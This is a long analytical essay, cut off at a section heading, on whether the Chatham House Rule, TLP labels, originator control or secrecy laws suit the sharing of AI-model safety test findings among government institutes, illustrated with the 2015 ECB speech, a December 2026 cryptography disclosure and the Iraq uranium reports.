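The Luxembourg computer-security centre CIRCL has built the Rule into this system. CIRCL's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2* describes an extra tag, TLP:EX:CHR, which forbids recipients to disclose the source. The sender can add it if, for example, the person who reported a software flaw wants to stay anonymous. A document marked "TLP:AMBER TLP:EX:CHR" may circulate within the recipient's organisation and among its clients, but without the source's name.

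Despite its name, CIRCL's tag adopts only part of the Rule. It forbids naming the source, but it doesn't protect other participants or give permission to use the information. The colour label determines how the content may be shared. The tag is CIRCL's own extension, and FIRST recognises only the labels in its own standard, so a sender outside CIRCL's community would need to explain what the tag means.

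FIRST separates the two matters more thoroughly in its Information Exchange Policy, a format for attaching handling instructions to security data, often so that software can read them. MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo (2019), in *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition*, explain that senders needed to convey more than how far information may travel. Their format has one field for the TLP colour and another for attribution, with three possible values:

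- MAY: recipients may name the provider when they share the information further.
- MUST: they have to name the provider.
- MUST NOT: they have to leave the provider out.

Every valid policy must fill in both fields, so a sender who chooses a colour must also choose an attribution value. The Rule has no equivalent to the MUST value, which would suit an institute that wants its name to stay on a score. The MUST NOT value comes with a warning that people may still work out the provider from the information itself. As a similar precaution, REN-ISAC members should paraphrase emails instead of forwarding them, because the headers can reveal where they came from.

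Another field sets how the recipient may use the information, ranging from taking no action, through asking the provider first or acting only inside the recipient's own network, to doing anything. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI likewise keeps a separate marking for permitted actions, since even a defensive step can show an attacker what the defenders know. MacDonald and colleagues also provide an end date, without which a policy applies forever. When sharing a finding, A could restrict the model's name until M launches and the test method for longer. Like TLP, the policy is not a legal agreement.

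### Originator control

Intelligence services give the source of information the most control over what happens to it. Under originator control, which they also call the third-party rule, a recipient needs the supplier's consent before passing information on or using it for a new purpose. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, in *Surveillance by intelligence services*, calls this the dominant principle of international intelligence cooperation. For instance, a partner service that receives a report about a terrorist plot could not give it to a third country or use it in a tax investigation without the supplier's consent.

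The rule protects the supplier's sources and gives partners a reason to trust each other. *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation* adds a less obvious purpose, to stop a service from receiving a single report by several routes and mistaking the copies for independent confirmation. The Chatham House Rule would make that mistake easier with a test result. If three institutes repeated A's score without naming A, a minister might well think that all three had tested M.

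ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, sets out the US version of the rule in its guidance, *Application of Dissemination Controls*. A recipient may share marked intelligence within its own organisation and with its headquarters, but it needs the originator's permission before sharing it with anyone else or taking "investigative, operational, or legal action" on it. The originator must review a request within three days, and any extension should generally not exceed seven days. Urgent requests get an answer within 24 hours. An originator who refuses must give written reasons, and the recipient can appeal.

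American agencies may use this marking only on classified intelligence that meets set criteria, and they must apply it explicitly. Under ODNI's *ICD 710*, recipients may generally pass on classified intelligence created since 28 June 2010 if it carries no such marking. By default, they may not pass on older material. British services often attach written caveats to the intelligence they give foreign partners. These caveats set out how the partner is to use it, according to the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

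A service that ignores the rule risks losing its partner's intelligence. Individuals who leak classified material also risk prosecution. A US directive reposted by The Black Vault refers to officials' duty to report possible crimes to the Attorney General. But obeying the rule has a drawback, because agencies also use it to keep their own oversight bodies from seeing what they exchange with foreign partners, according to *Surveillance by intelligence services*.

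### The answers in one table

These are the usual answers, but the parties can nearly always agree on different ones. A non-disclosure agreement has no fixed answers until the parties agree on its terms.

| Practice | May a recipient name the source? | Repeat the content in public? | Pass it on privately? | Use it for any purpose? | What happens on a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham House Rule | No, nor any other participant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loss of trust; exclusion if the host has sanctions |
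| Off the record | No | No | AP's definition does not forbid it | Not for publication; AP allows it as a lead | The source stops talking; AP may discipline its staff |
| On background | Only by the agreed description | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the agreed conditions | As for off the record |
| Council on Foreign Relations rule | Only privately, as in a limited internal memo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspension or loss of membership |
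| Closed diplomatic session | Yes, to her own government | Only what the parties agree to announce | Within her own government | Usually for her government's own policy | Protest; less frankness later |
| Track II dialogue | Usually no | Usually yes, if the organiser adopts the Rule | Usually yes | Usually yes | Loss of trust; no further invitations |
| Non-disclosure agreement | As the contract provides | No | Only to people the contract allows | Only for the stated purpose | Damages or a court order |
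| TLP | Yes, unless the source objects | Only if CLEAR | As far as the label allows | Mostly yes; AMBER is for protection | Loss of trust; group sanctions |
| Originator control | Within the permitted audience | Only with consent | Only with consent, beyond her own organisation | Only for the original purpose | Loss of access; possible prosecution if classified |

### The next morning

Suppose A's official tells the nine counterparts about model M. The next day, an official at one of them, Institute B, wants to warn her country's cyber agency, ask developer D whether it will repair the safeguard, and perhaps publish a warning.

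If A spoke under the Rule alone, a listener could post the score and an exact account of how the safeguard fails, as long as she identified neither A nor anyone else at the meeting. That would be reckless, and some other law or contract might forbid it, but it would not break the Rule.

If A labelled the finding TLP:AMBER, she may brief colleagues at B who need to know, and they can start preparing their own tests for release day. She may not publish anything. She also may not be allowed to warn the cyber agency, because AMBER covers those who receive cybersecurity services from B, and a national cyber agency is more likely to provide such services than to receive them. Unless both bodies count as one organisation, she should ask A first. D is not B's client either, so she needs permission to approach D. TLP:GREEN would let her warn the agency, but it would also let recipients tell the whole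 cybersecurity community, which is too many people to trust with an unrepaired safeguard. A would do better to choose AMBER and add a sentence that permits each counterpart to tell its national cyber agency.

If the ten institutes had agreed to originator control on the American pattern, she could tell colleagues inside B but would need A's permission to tell anyone else. A seven-day wait would use up a third of the three weeks before M's release, but with the 24-hour procedure she could still warn the agency in good time.

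These terms also differ on whether the EU's AI Office could open an inquiry into D based on what it had heard. The Rule would allow it to. Originator control would require A's consent first, because A shared the finding for scientific and protective purposes, and enforcement is a new purpose. AMBER's definition refers to protecting the recipient's organisation and its clients and preventing further harm, and a regulator could argue either way about whether an inquiry fits.

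### Four combinations

Non-attribution and content confidentiality are independent of each other. A source can ask for either, both or neither, and each of the four combinations is already in use:

| | Recipients may name the source | Recipients may not name the source |
|---|---|---|
| **Content is free** | On the record; TLP:CLEAR | The Chatham House Rule |
| **Content is restricted** | TLP:AMBER; originator control | TLP:AMBER with CIRCL's tag |

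The score and the failed safeguard belong in the lower left cell. The discussion of what they mean is harder to place. Participants cannot discuss whether ten runs were enough without mentioning the runs, and under the Rule alone everyone would be free to repeat that information. The content of the discussion therefore needs to be restricted too, which A could do by applying both the Rule and a TLP:RED label to that part of the meeting.

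## The Rule leaves the information itself free to use

Institute A would need the extra label because the Rule does nothing to keep what people say inside the room. Here is the argument, step by step:

1. The Rule lets participants use what they hear for any purpose and repeat it to anyone, as long as they identify nobody who was there.
2. The main danger in a finding comes from its content, such as how a safeguard fails.
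3. A rule protects against a danger only if it forbids the conduct that would cause it.

If all three are true, the Rule does not protect against the main danger in a finding. Anyone who wants to rely on the Rule alone has to reject one of them.

### Testing the premises

The Rule lets participants publish the information they receive as well as use it privately, as an official would if she used a score to plan her own tests and told nobody. The ban on naming speakers would have little point if participants could tell outsiders nothing, and Chatham House describes the Rule's guiding spirit as "share the information you receive".

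The claim about danger holds for facts such as the test method, but not for an official's frank doubts about developer D, because there the sensitive part is the official's name. The argument therefore covers the most serious risks of sharing a finding, but not all of them.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, because hiding a source can indirectly protect the content. People discount claims that have no named source. If a newspaper reports M's score without saying who measured it, D can dismiss the story as rumour, and some readers will believe D. Hiding the source therefore gives the score some protection, but it does little to protect the failed safeguard, since an attacker who reads how it fails can try the method once M is on sale.

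### A central banker's dinner speech

In the spring of 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, was buying an average of €60 billion of bonds a month. Investors watched the pace closely because purchases on that scale affect bond prices and the value of the euro.

On the evening of 18 May, Benoît Cœuré, the member of the ECB's Executive Board in charge of market operations, spoke at a private dinner in London to guests including hedge fund managers, bankers and academics. According to The Irish Times' *O’Reilly challenges ECB for disclosing bond plans over dinner*, the dinner followed a conference at Imperial College, and one of the co-organisers was a research centre funded by the hedge fund Brevan Howard.

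Most of Cœuré's speech, later published as *How binding is the zero lower bound?* (Cœuré, 2015), was about negative interest rates. But he also told the guests that the ECB was "moderately frontloading" its bond purchases. It would buy somewhat more in May and June and less in the holiday weeks from mid-July, when fewer people trade.

An ECB spokesman quoted by ForexLive (2015) described Cœuré's address as "an evening speech under the Chatham House rule, which wouldn't normally be published". This time the bank had meant to post the text during the speech, but it appeared only at around 7 the next morning, London time. The euro then fell by about 1% against the dollar, according to MarketPulse, and stock and bond prices jumped. RTÉ's *Ombudsman challenges ECB over early disclosure of details to hedge funds* adds that the euro had also dropped sharply at around the time of the speech. It was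 unclear why the euro fell then, or whether any guest had traded on the news.

The evidence that the Rule applied seems to be the spokesman's remark. The bank's later formal account does not mention the Rule, and publishing the speech under Cœuré's name, as was planned, would have removed the protection the Rule offers a speaker.

Two days after the dinner, the ECB stopped sending journalists advance copies of speeches under embargo. It called this a tightening of procedures, but the change may have made the problem worse. Jones points out in *ECB scraps embargoed media speeches in wake of hedge fund storm* that embargoed copies let news outlets report a speech while it was being given, which left people in the room less time to trade on it.

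Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, investigates maladministration in EU institutions. On 27 May 2015 she wrote to the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, that "potentially market sensitive information" appeared to have gone to a limited audience, and asked for a detailed account within two weeks (O'Reilly, 2015). She told reporters she had no reason to think anything sinister had happened, but that something had gone wrong in the process.

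The ECB (2015) replied on 10 June that the frontloading was already visible in its weekly figures. Its purchases of public-sector bonds had risen from €10.0 billion in the figures published on 4 May to €13.7 billion in each of the next two weeks. It published the second of those totals on the afternoon of the dinner. Purchases did not accelerate after the speech; the next three weekly totals were between €11.8 billion and €12.9 billion. The bank blamed the late posting on internal miscommunication about publishing outside office hours. It also denied that its board members use private events to disclose confidential or market-sensitive information.

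The Covered Bond Report gives the bank some independent support, reporting that a Barclays analyst had anticipated the move that same afternoon after seeing the weekly figures. But investors could not tell from two weeks of higher purchases whether the rise was deliberate or how long it would last, and Cœuré told his audience both. The market's reaction the next morning suggests that many investors had not worked this out, although some may have been responding to what he said about negative rates.

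Even if the ECB's reply is right in every respect, the guests heard the bank's explanation hours before everyone else, and the Rule did not restrict what they could do with it. A fund manager could have sold euros that night, or phoned her clients to say that the ECB was buying early, and kept the Rule by leaving out Cœuré's name. Financial law might have prohibited either. If the speech did no harm, that was because the ECB published its purchases every Monday, a practice that had little to do with the terms of the dinner.

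The ECB's eventual remedy also concerned content. Draghi (2015) told a member of the European Parliament in September that the bank was reviewing its policy on speaking engagements. In October the ECB (2015) published three guiding principles intended to keep market-sensitive information from reaching select groups. Board members could still attend private events, but they were not to share such information there.

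### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Eleven years later, two AI companies attached their names to a discovery but kept its content secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. This progress stayed secret for months.

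On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the companies or the algorithms, so the public did not yet know the exact source or content of the disclosures.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the news the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

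On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They still published enough for defenders to act on, saying that the weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards and that organisations should therefore move to those quickly.

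Whitehouse's briefing was almost the opposite of what the Rule allows. He said which country his information came from, which the Rule would have forbidden if he had heard it from an American official at a meeting. He refused to repeat the technical content, but the Rule would have let him name the algorithms, even to journalists, as long as he didn't reveal that the information came from the Americans.

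Some of the content may have got out anyway. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the wording of the agency's new guidance with its standing recommendations. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of methods that protects much of the internet, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Critics replied that the NSA had dropped one of those curves, P-256, from its approved list years earlier, so its absence proved little. The security writer Bruce Schneier later reported that "a reliable source" had told him P-256 was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from most people. Nothing suggests that his source heard this at a meeting under the Rule, but Schneier repeated the information without identifying the source, which the Rule permits.

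Withholding content also has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people panic without solid information, and that a panicked migration to new encryption will cost more and disrupt more than a planned one. An institute that warned its counterparts only of "a serious problem with an upcoming model" might cause similar panic. That is a reason to give full details to the few people who have to act on them.

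The cryptographic flaws are in mathematics that systems all over the internet already rely on, so no developer can fix them before launch. A's finding concerns M's safeguard, which D can still repair, so a short period of secrecy is more useful in A's case.

### Both patterns applied to model M

What an official at Institute B may tell other people about M depends on which pattern A chose.

| B's official speaks to | Under the Rule alone | If A puts its name to the finding and restricts the content |
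|---|---|---|
| Her ministry | Everything except who supplied it or attended | That A has found a serious problem, with as much detail as A permits |
| AI companies in her country | The same, including the test method if A described it | What to check in their own safeguards, if A agrees |
| The press | The same | At most, that A has found a problem and is withholding the details |

Under the Rule, the ministry would get all of the facts but could not learn from B whom to ask about them. The Rule also does not bind the ministry's staff, who did not attend the meeting and have agreed to nothing, so they would break no promise to A by passing the finding on.

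A company in B's country might put the news to good use by checking whether its own models have the same weakness. If it competes with D, it might also bring its launch forward to beat M to market. The Rule allows B's official to tell the company whichever way it would use the news.

With the content restricted, the ministry and the companies would have less to work with, but they would know that a competent institute backed the warning. However, advice can reveal the reason for it. If B told companies to strengthen one particular filter, an attentive reader could work out why, as Valsorda did from the NSA's advice. People might also guess D's name, since few developers are likely to have a major launch three weeks away.

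### Would officials hold back anyway?

Defenders of the Rule can fairly reply that an official who is free to ruin A's trust still has a reason not to, since she will be at the next meeting too. Most people don't repeat dangerous details just because they're allowed to. B also has a reason to keep quiet, because it wants to hear A's next finding.

That interest has limits. Suppose B gains *G* by passing the finding on and loses *L* if A stops sharing with it, and *p* is the chance that A traces the leak to B. On self-interest alone, B keeps quiet only if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. *L* may be large for an institute with no access to unreleased models of its own. But A has told nine counterparts. If A could only guess which of them had talked, *p* would be one in nine, and *L* would have to be more than nine times *G* to keep B quiet. And if A did trace the leak, B could answer that the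 Rule allowed it.

The events of December 2026 give the defenders little support. The secret held for months and Whitehouse gave away no algorithms, but he had received the information through classified channels. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have sworn secrecy and could lose access to further information if they talk. Because they were following restrictions on content, their silence is poor evidence of what they would do out of courtesy.

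Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet services company Cloudflare, went further than Whitehouse. He posted on 2 December that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details. When someone asked what was affected, he told them to assume it was anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, which covers most of today's web encryption. He revealed no method, but *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reports that bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell as much as 14% after the posts, from about $59,300 to about $50,900. Traders were also reacting to the government's warnings and to movements in four long-dormant bitcoin wallets, so the posts cannot account for all of the fall.

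Prince may well have spoken because he thought the public needed to hurry, and there is no public evidence that he broke the terms of his briefing. He softened his tone within hours and later deleted one of his replies. But Cloudflare already offered post-quantum encryption, and its shares rose 15% the next day, according to Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet*. A recipient may benefit from speaking, as B might if its country has a developer that competes with D.

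Courtesy is also a weak restraint on someone who believes she has a duty to speak. B's official works for her own government. If M later helped someone attack a hospital in her country, she would have to explain why she had kept quiet, and she could not blame the Rule. Most people would think she was right to warn her ministry. It is much less clear whether she should also have told the hospital, its software supplier or a journalist, and the ten institutes would probably disagree. If A wants them all to observe the same limit, it will have to specify whom they may tell.

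## Whether the source of a test result can be hidden, and what hiding it costs

Under the Rule, participants may share a finding but may not reveal to outsiders who supplied it. The source is hard to hide when the finding comes from a test of an unreleased model, because the result itself contains clues to the institute that produced it. If the institute's identity does stay hidden, the people who receive the result lose information they need to judge it.

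### Anonymity sets

An anonymity set is the group of possible sources that an outsider cannot tell apart. A remark attributed to "someone at a conference of 500 people" has an anonymity set of 500. If the outsider also learns that the speaker was a Kenyan cryptographer, the set may shrink to one, even though nobody has revealed a name.

*k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) gave this idea a precise form for tables of personal data. Medical records can identify patients even without names, though organisations often assume they can't. The insurance commission for state employees in Massachusetts removed the names from records on about 135,000 people and, believing the records anonymous, gave a copy to researchers and sold one to industry. The records still included each patient's postcode, birth date and sex. Sweeney paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which gave the same three facts beside each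 voter's name. The state's governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge. Six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his postcode area, so anyone with both lists could find his medical history. Sweeney had estimated in an earlier study that these three facts were probably enough to single out 87% of Americans.

A quasi-identifier is a set of facts that together can identify someone. A table is *k*-anonymous if every combination of those facts that appears in it appears at least *k* times. When *k* is 5, someone who knows a patient's postcode, birth date and sex can't narrow the search to fewer than five records by matching. Sweeney warns that other kinds of inference may still pick a person out. The method also depends on the data holder knowing which facts outsiders could match against other lists, and the holder can never be sure of that.

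### Ten members, perhaps two suspects

An unattributed finding still contains details that can help identify its source, such as the type of test, the number of runs, the software, the date and even the spelling. If the finding comes from the Network, an outsider starts with ten possible sources and can rule out any member without access to unreleased models, though the Network does not publish a list of members that have it. The British and American institutes have the closest ties to the leading developers, so most outsiders would suspect them first.

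Suppose an outsider thinks that two institutes are equally likely to be the source. The finding describes a test that the first would run with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1. The probability that the first is the source is then:

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.89

Either institute could still be the source, but an outsider who named the first would be right about eight times in nine. Counting the possible sources, as *k*-anonymity does, overstates the protection when some are much more likely than others.

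Further clues make the source easier to identify. Suppose the finding gives a median cost, which the first institute includes in 60% of its results and the second in 30%. If this habit is unrelated to the choice of test, the odds that the first institute is the source double from 8 to 1 to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

AISI has published results on simulated company networks in much the same form as the example finding, with the number of successful runs and a median cost. An outsider who had read them would probably guess that Institute A was the British one. If the guess was wrong, AISI would be blamed for something it had not said, and it could hardly deny being the source without casting suspicion on another institute.

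How well A can stay anonymous also depends on who is trying to identify it. The Rule protects A best from journalists and rival companies, who know the least. It does little against developer D, which knows where it sent model M and can identify A without further clues if A was the only recipient.

### The identity dilemma

A could try to hide better by leaving out M's name. That leads to a dilemma:

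1. A's counterparts can act on the finding only if they know which model it concerns.
2. Anyone who knows which model it concerns can usually work out who tested it.
3. So A must either send something its counterparts cannot act on, or expose D and probably itself.

The first premise holds for most of what a counterpart would want to do. Without M's name, Institute B cannot ask D about the safeguard, prepare its own tests for release day, or tell its cyber agency which product to watch. Sweeney describes the same problem with personal data, where removing everything that might identify someone can leave the data "practically useless".

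Some test results are useful even when the model isn't named. If A described how the safeguard failed without naming M, B could check whether models made in its own country have the same fault. The members also learned a good deal from their third joint exercise, in which the models' names were masked, because they were comparing testing methods. A warning about a particular product is less useful without the product's name.

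The second premise depends on how many institutes have the model. If D had given M to eight of the ten, naming M would reveal little about the source. But every extra tester is another possible leak, so developers have a reason to keep the number small. Developers also often name their government testers when they release a model, so a source who was hard to identify before the release may be obvious afterwards.

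### Delay, pooling and thresholds

A could wait until M is on sale, when a leak would do D much less harm. But A's counterparts would then lose the three weeks they could have used to prepare, and users could exploit the broken safeguard from the first day.

Waiting does not hide A either, particularly if A later publishes its own report. Sweeney calls the danger a complementary release attack. In her example, a data holder publishes two versions of a medical table. One blurs some patients' race and postcode, and the other blurs some birth dates and sexes. Each version is *k*-anonymous, but both list the patients' complaints, so a reader can use these to match rows and recover enough of the blurred details to single people out. A would run the same risk if it circulated an unattributed summary before launch and published its full results afterwards, because anyone could match the "8 of 10"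 and the "$170". Sweeney's remedy is to base each later release on the first and make it no more specific. For A, that would mean never publishing its detailed results, which would be a serious loss for a research body.

The Network could instead pool results. It might tell members that two of the five unreleased models tested that quarter had broken into a simulated company network. A reader with no other information would put the chance that M was one of them at 40%. This needs five unreleased models at about the same time, and waiting for them is another form of delay. It also fails in several ordinary situations:

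- If all five models succeed, everyone knows that M did.
- If only two institutes contribute, each can subtract its own results and read off the other's.
- If the next bulletin counts six models and three successes, readers can tell that the new model succeeded. Sweeney describes a similar attack on tables that grow over time.

Even when pooling works, B still does not know which developer to call.

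It would be better for the members to agree on a threshold in advance, such as success in at least half of the runs, and for A to report only that M had reached it. B would learn how serious the problem was, while A kept its method secret and D avoided an exact ranking against its rivals. But a yes or no hides uncertainty. Ten runs are too few to rule out a true success rate of 49%, just below the threshold, and a reader who saw only "yes" would not know that.

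A threshold report is also not much use without the model's name. OpenAI's early warning about Astra gave both the name and the level, but OpenAI was speaking for itself and had no source to hide. An institute that names the model gives outsiders the best clue to its own identity. Threshold reports are therefore a poor way to protect the source of a finding, though they protect its content well.

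### What recipients lose

Suppose A does stay hidden, perhaps because D gave M to several institutes. An official at B who missed the meeting hears from a colleague that M broke into a simulated network in 8 of 10 runs. The colleague follows the Rule strictly and will not say who ran the test.

A recipient would trust a test result more if it came from an institute with years of experience in cyber testing than from one that had started in the spring. If the source is hidden, the recipient also has nobody to ask about the setup, and such questions can change a result, as they did with Singapore's mathematics score in the Network's first joint exercise.

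She could not reproduce the test either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model's version and provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings. It warns that without these details, logs "may not be interpretable or reproducible in the future". An institute that wants to stay anonymous would have to remove much of this record, because its code may reveal its identity.

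She may also count one result twice. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that an ordinary user could defeat M's safeguard, and then she receives a report that the safeguard fails. If such a report is six times as likely when the safeguard is weak as when it is sound (a likelihood ratio of 6), her odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, or a probability of 60%.

She then receives a second report through another institute, also without a source. If that institute ran its own test, her odds multiply by six again, to 36 to 4, and she should be 90% sure. If it is repeating what A said at the meeting, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 60%. She can't tell which is true, yet a government might reasonably restrict a product at 90% and only ask questions at 60%.

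A careful official would allow for not knowing whether the two reports share a source, but she may then give a real second test too little weight. Suppose that a tester would report a failure 60% of the time if the safeguard was weak and 10% of the time if it was sound, and that she sees a 50% chance that the reports share a source. The chance of receiving both is then 48% if the safeguard is weak and 5.5% if it is sound, which raises her estimate that it is weak to about 69%. If a second institute did test M, most of the value of its work has been lost because nobody would say whose work it was.

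### The uranium reports

Intelligence officers use the term "circular reporting" when one report reaches a reader by several routes and looks like several reports. A well-documented case comes from the months before the March 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the American and British governments argued that Iraq was trying to obtain uranium from Africa for nuclear weapons.

Between October 2001 and March 2002 the CIA circulated three reports from a single foreign intelligence service about a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. Press reports widely identified the service as Italian, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. The CIA described it to readers only as a "foreign government service", and the service did not tell the CIA how it had obtained the information. The second report added what it presented as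 the "verbatim text" of the agreement. Analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency found it more impressive than the first, although the same service had supplied both.

In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of documents that appeared to record the sale. A State Department analyst soon suspected they were fakes. CIA analysts did not get copies until January 2003, partly because they believed they already had the text. The US Senate's intelligence committee judged in *Niger Conclusions*, part of its 2004 report, that the CIA analysts should have tried to obtain the documents in October. It added that even after getting copies, neither agency's analysts examined them carefully enough to see the obvious problems.

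On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told the Security Council that the documents were forgeries. The CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The CIA then concluded that its three earlier reports were based on the same forgeries and withdrew the reports. The reports and the documents had seemed to support each other even though they had a common origin.

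The British part of the story is less clear. Britain had published its own claim about African uranium in September 2002, and President George W. Bush cited it in his State of the Union address the following January. A CIA official and a White House official had agreed that the speech should cite the British paper because it was already public. Yet according to a memorandum described by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the CIA had told Congress that this was one of two issues on which it differed from British intelligence. Listeners had no way of knowing about the disagreement, so it must have sounded to them as though two governments were vouching for the claim.

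Prime Minister Tony Blair later said that Britain had relied on "separate intelligence", not the forgeries. An official inquiry under Lord Butler agreed (PBS, 2004). The Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* quotes the inquiry's finding that the intelligence came from "several different sources" and was credible. The Carnegie Endowment observes that this intelligence seems to concern an alleged Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999. A former prime minister of Niger had also told a CIA envoy that he met an Iraqi delegation that year and assumed it wanted uranium. So the American reports of a sale were circular, but the British claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium may well have had independent support.

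Naming the supplier would not have been enough to prevent the mistake, because the CIA already knew which service had sent its three reports but not where that service had got them. Careless reading of the documents probably did as much damage as the hidden origin. To avoid a similar mistake, an institute in the Network that passes on a finding should say whether it ran the test itself or is repeating someone else's result.

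In February 2003, the CIA asked another foreign service to confirm that its information about a uranium deal had not come from a third service. The service replied that the information was of "national origin". B's official could not ask the same question, because she does not know who supplied the finding.

### Who can check an unattributed claim

Legislators and the public know less about the source of a result than any institute does. Suppose B's minister bars public bodies from using M because "an international partner" has found a dangerous weakness. Members of parliament cannot ask how the partner tested M, or whether its country has a company that competes with D, so they have to trust the minister, who may also be relying on someone else's word.

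*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Mark Bovens's three conditions of accountability: others must be able to observe what an official or organisation does, a competent body must be able to demand a justification, and it must be able to impose consequences. An unattributed claim fails the first condition, which leaves little to debate or punish. Rost points to a related gap in Britain, where nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to give AISI access to a model before release.

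British MPs faced this problem over Iraq. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Decision to go to War in Iraq* (2003) examined the claims in the government's September dossier. The Foreign Office told the committee that the uranium claim drew on more than one source, but ministers would not give details. The MPs found it "very odd indeed" that the government denied relying on forged documents yet was still reviewing its other evidence eight months later. They wrote that they could not know whether the intelligence was faulty without access to it or to the people who handled it.

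The committee was better able to assess the dossier's claim that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. It knew that the claim came from a single uncorroborated source, and concluded that the dossier should not have given it such prominence. The committee needed only the number of sources to make that criticism, not the source's name.

Defenders of non-attribution can fairly reply that a source hidden from the public need not be hidden from everyone. Institute A's name could stay on the finding within the Network and be removed from anything outsiders see. The other institutes could then judge the result, ask about it and avoid counting it twice. A government could also name the source to a parliamentary committee that meets in private.

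The Iraq inquiries only partly support that reply. The government refused the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee direct access to intelligence assessments, though the Foreign Secretary read out some extracts in private. Blair promised full co-operation to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which he had appointed, which reported to him and which met entirely in private. The Foreign Affairs Committee thought its own inquiry was more credible. Butler's inquiry gives the reply more support, because it had access to the intelligence and reached a judgment on the uranium claim that the MPs had been unable to reach a year earlier, but the public still had to take its word for what the intelligence contained.

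Sharing A's name with more bodies also makes a leak more likely. If each of the nine counterparts had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one did would be about 17%. If each also told its ministry and a parliamentary committee, 27 bodies would know, and at the same rate the chance would be about 42%. But outsiders can often guess the name anyway, so A loses little by letting more people know it, as long as it controls the test method and the details of the failed safeguard separately.

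Private scrutiny is less useful to a voter who hears the minister's announcement. The minister could still state how many separate tests support her decision and whether anyone outside the government has seen the results. In M's case, she would have to admit that there was only one test, which consisted of ten runs.

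## Laws that a meeting rule cannot override

The Chatham House Rule is only a promise between the people at a meeting. Officials at a Network meeting work for public bodies, and statutes determine what those bodies must keep secret and what they must release. If a journalist or a judge demands the documents behind a minister's claim, the Rule gives the minister no legal ground for refusing. An official can follow the Rule and still commit a crime, because it lets her repeat things that the law may forbid her to repeat.

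### When disclosure is an offence

The plainest prohibition is in the U.S. Trade Secrets Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. It bars all federal officers and employees, including CAISI's staff, from disclosing certain company information they receive through their work "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the Act requires their removal from their jobs.

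Besides trade secrets, the Act protects information about a company's processes, operations and style of work. It covers what officials learn "by reason of any examination or investigation" as well as what the company gives them, so a test result could well fall within it. It makes no exception for sharing with people who work for a friendly government. Hiding the source doesn't avoid the offence, which is revealing the information.

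Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page of court statistics, lists two in the 2026 fiscal year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, says the government must prove that a federal employee disclosed confidential information. A federal appeals court held in 1989 that the employee must also have known it was confidential. Most officials would probably worry more about losing their jobs than about going to prison.

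In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) the US Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can make a disclosure "authorized by law" only if the regulation rests on power that Congress gave the agency. A director's spoken approval is weaker than a regulation, and an agreement among ten institutes to follow the Rule is not law. The simplest protection is the developer's consent, which the developer can give in advance in a contract with the institute.

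In Britain, an official's legal position depends more on whether her superiors authorised the disclosure. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a civil servant commits an offence if, without lawful authority, she makes a damaging disclosure of certain kinds of information, including confidential information that Britain obtained from another state. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A disclosure that is part of her official duty has lawful authority, so an AISI official whose managers have told her to brief the Network should be safe under this Act. The developer could still sue the government for breach of confidence.

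The 1989 Act treats information from another state as confidential for as long as the terms on which Britain obtained it require it to be held in confidence, or the circumstances make it reasonable for that state to expect confidentiality. If Institute A shares a finding under the Rule alone, the terms allow recipients to use what they hear. A prosecutor would then have to rely on circumstances such as the closed meeting and the unreleased model. By choosing the Rule, A might weaken the protection that criminal law would otherwise give its finding.

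### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

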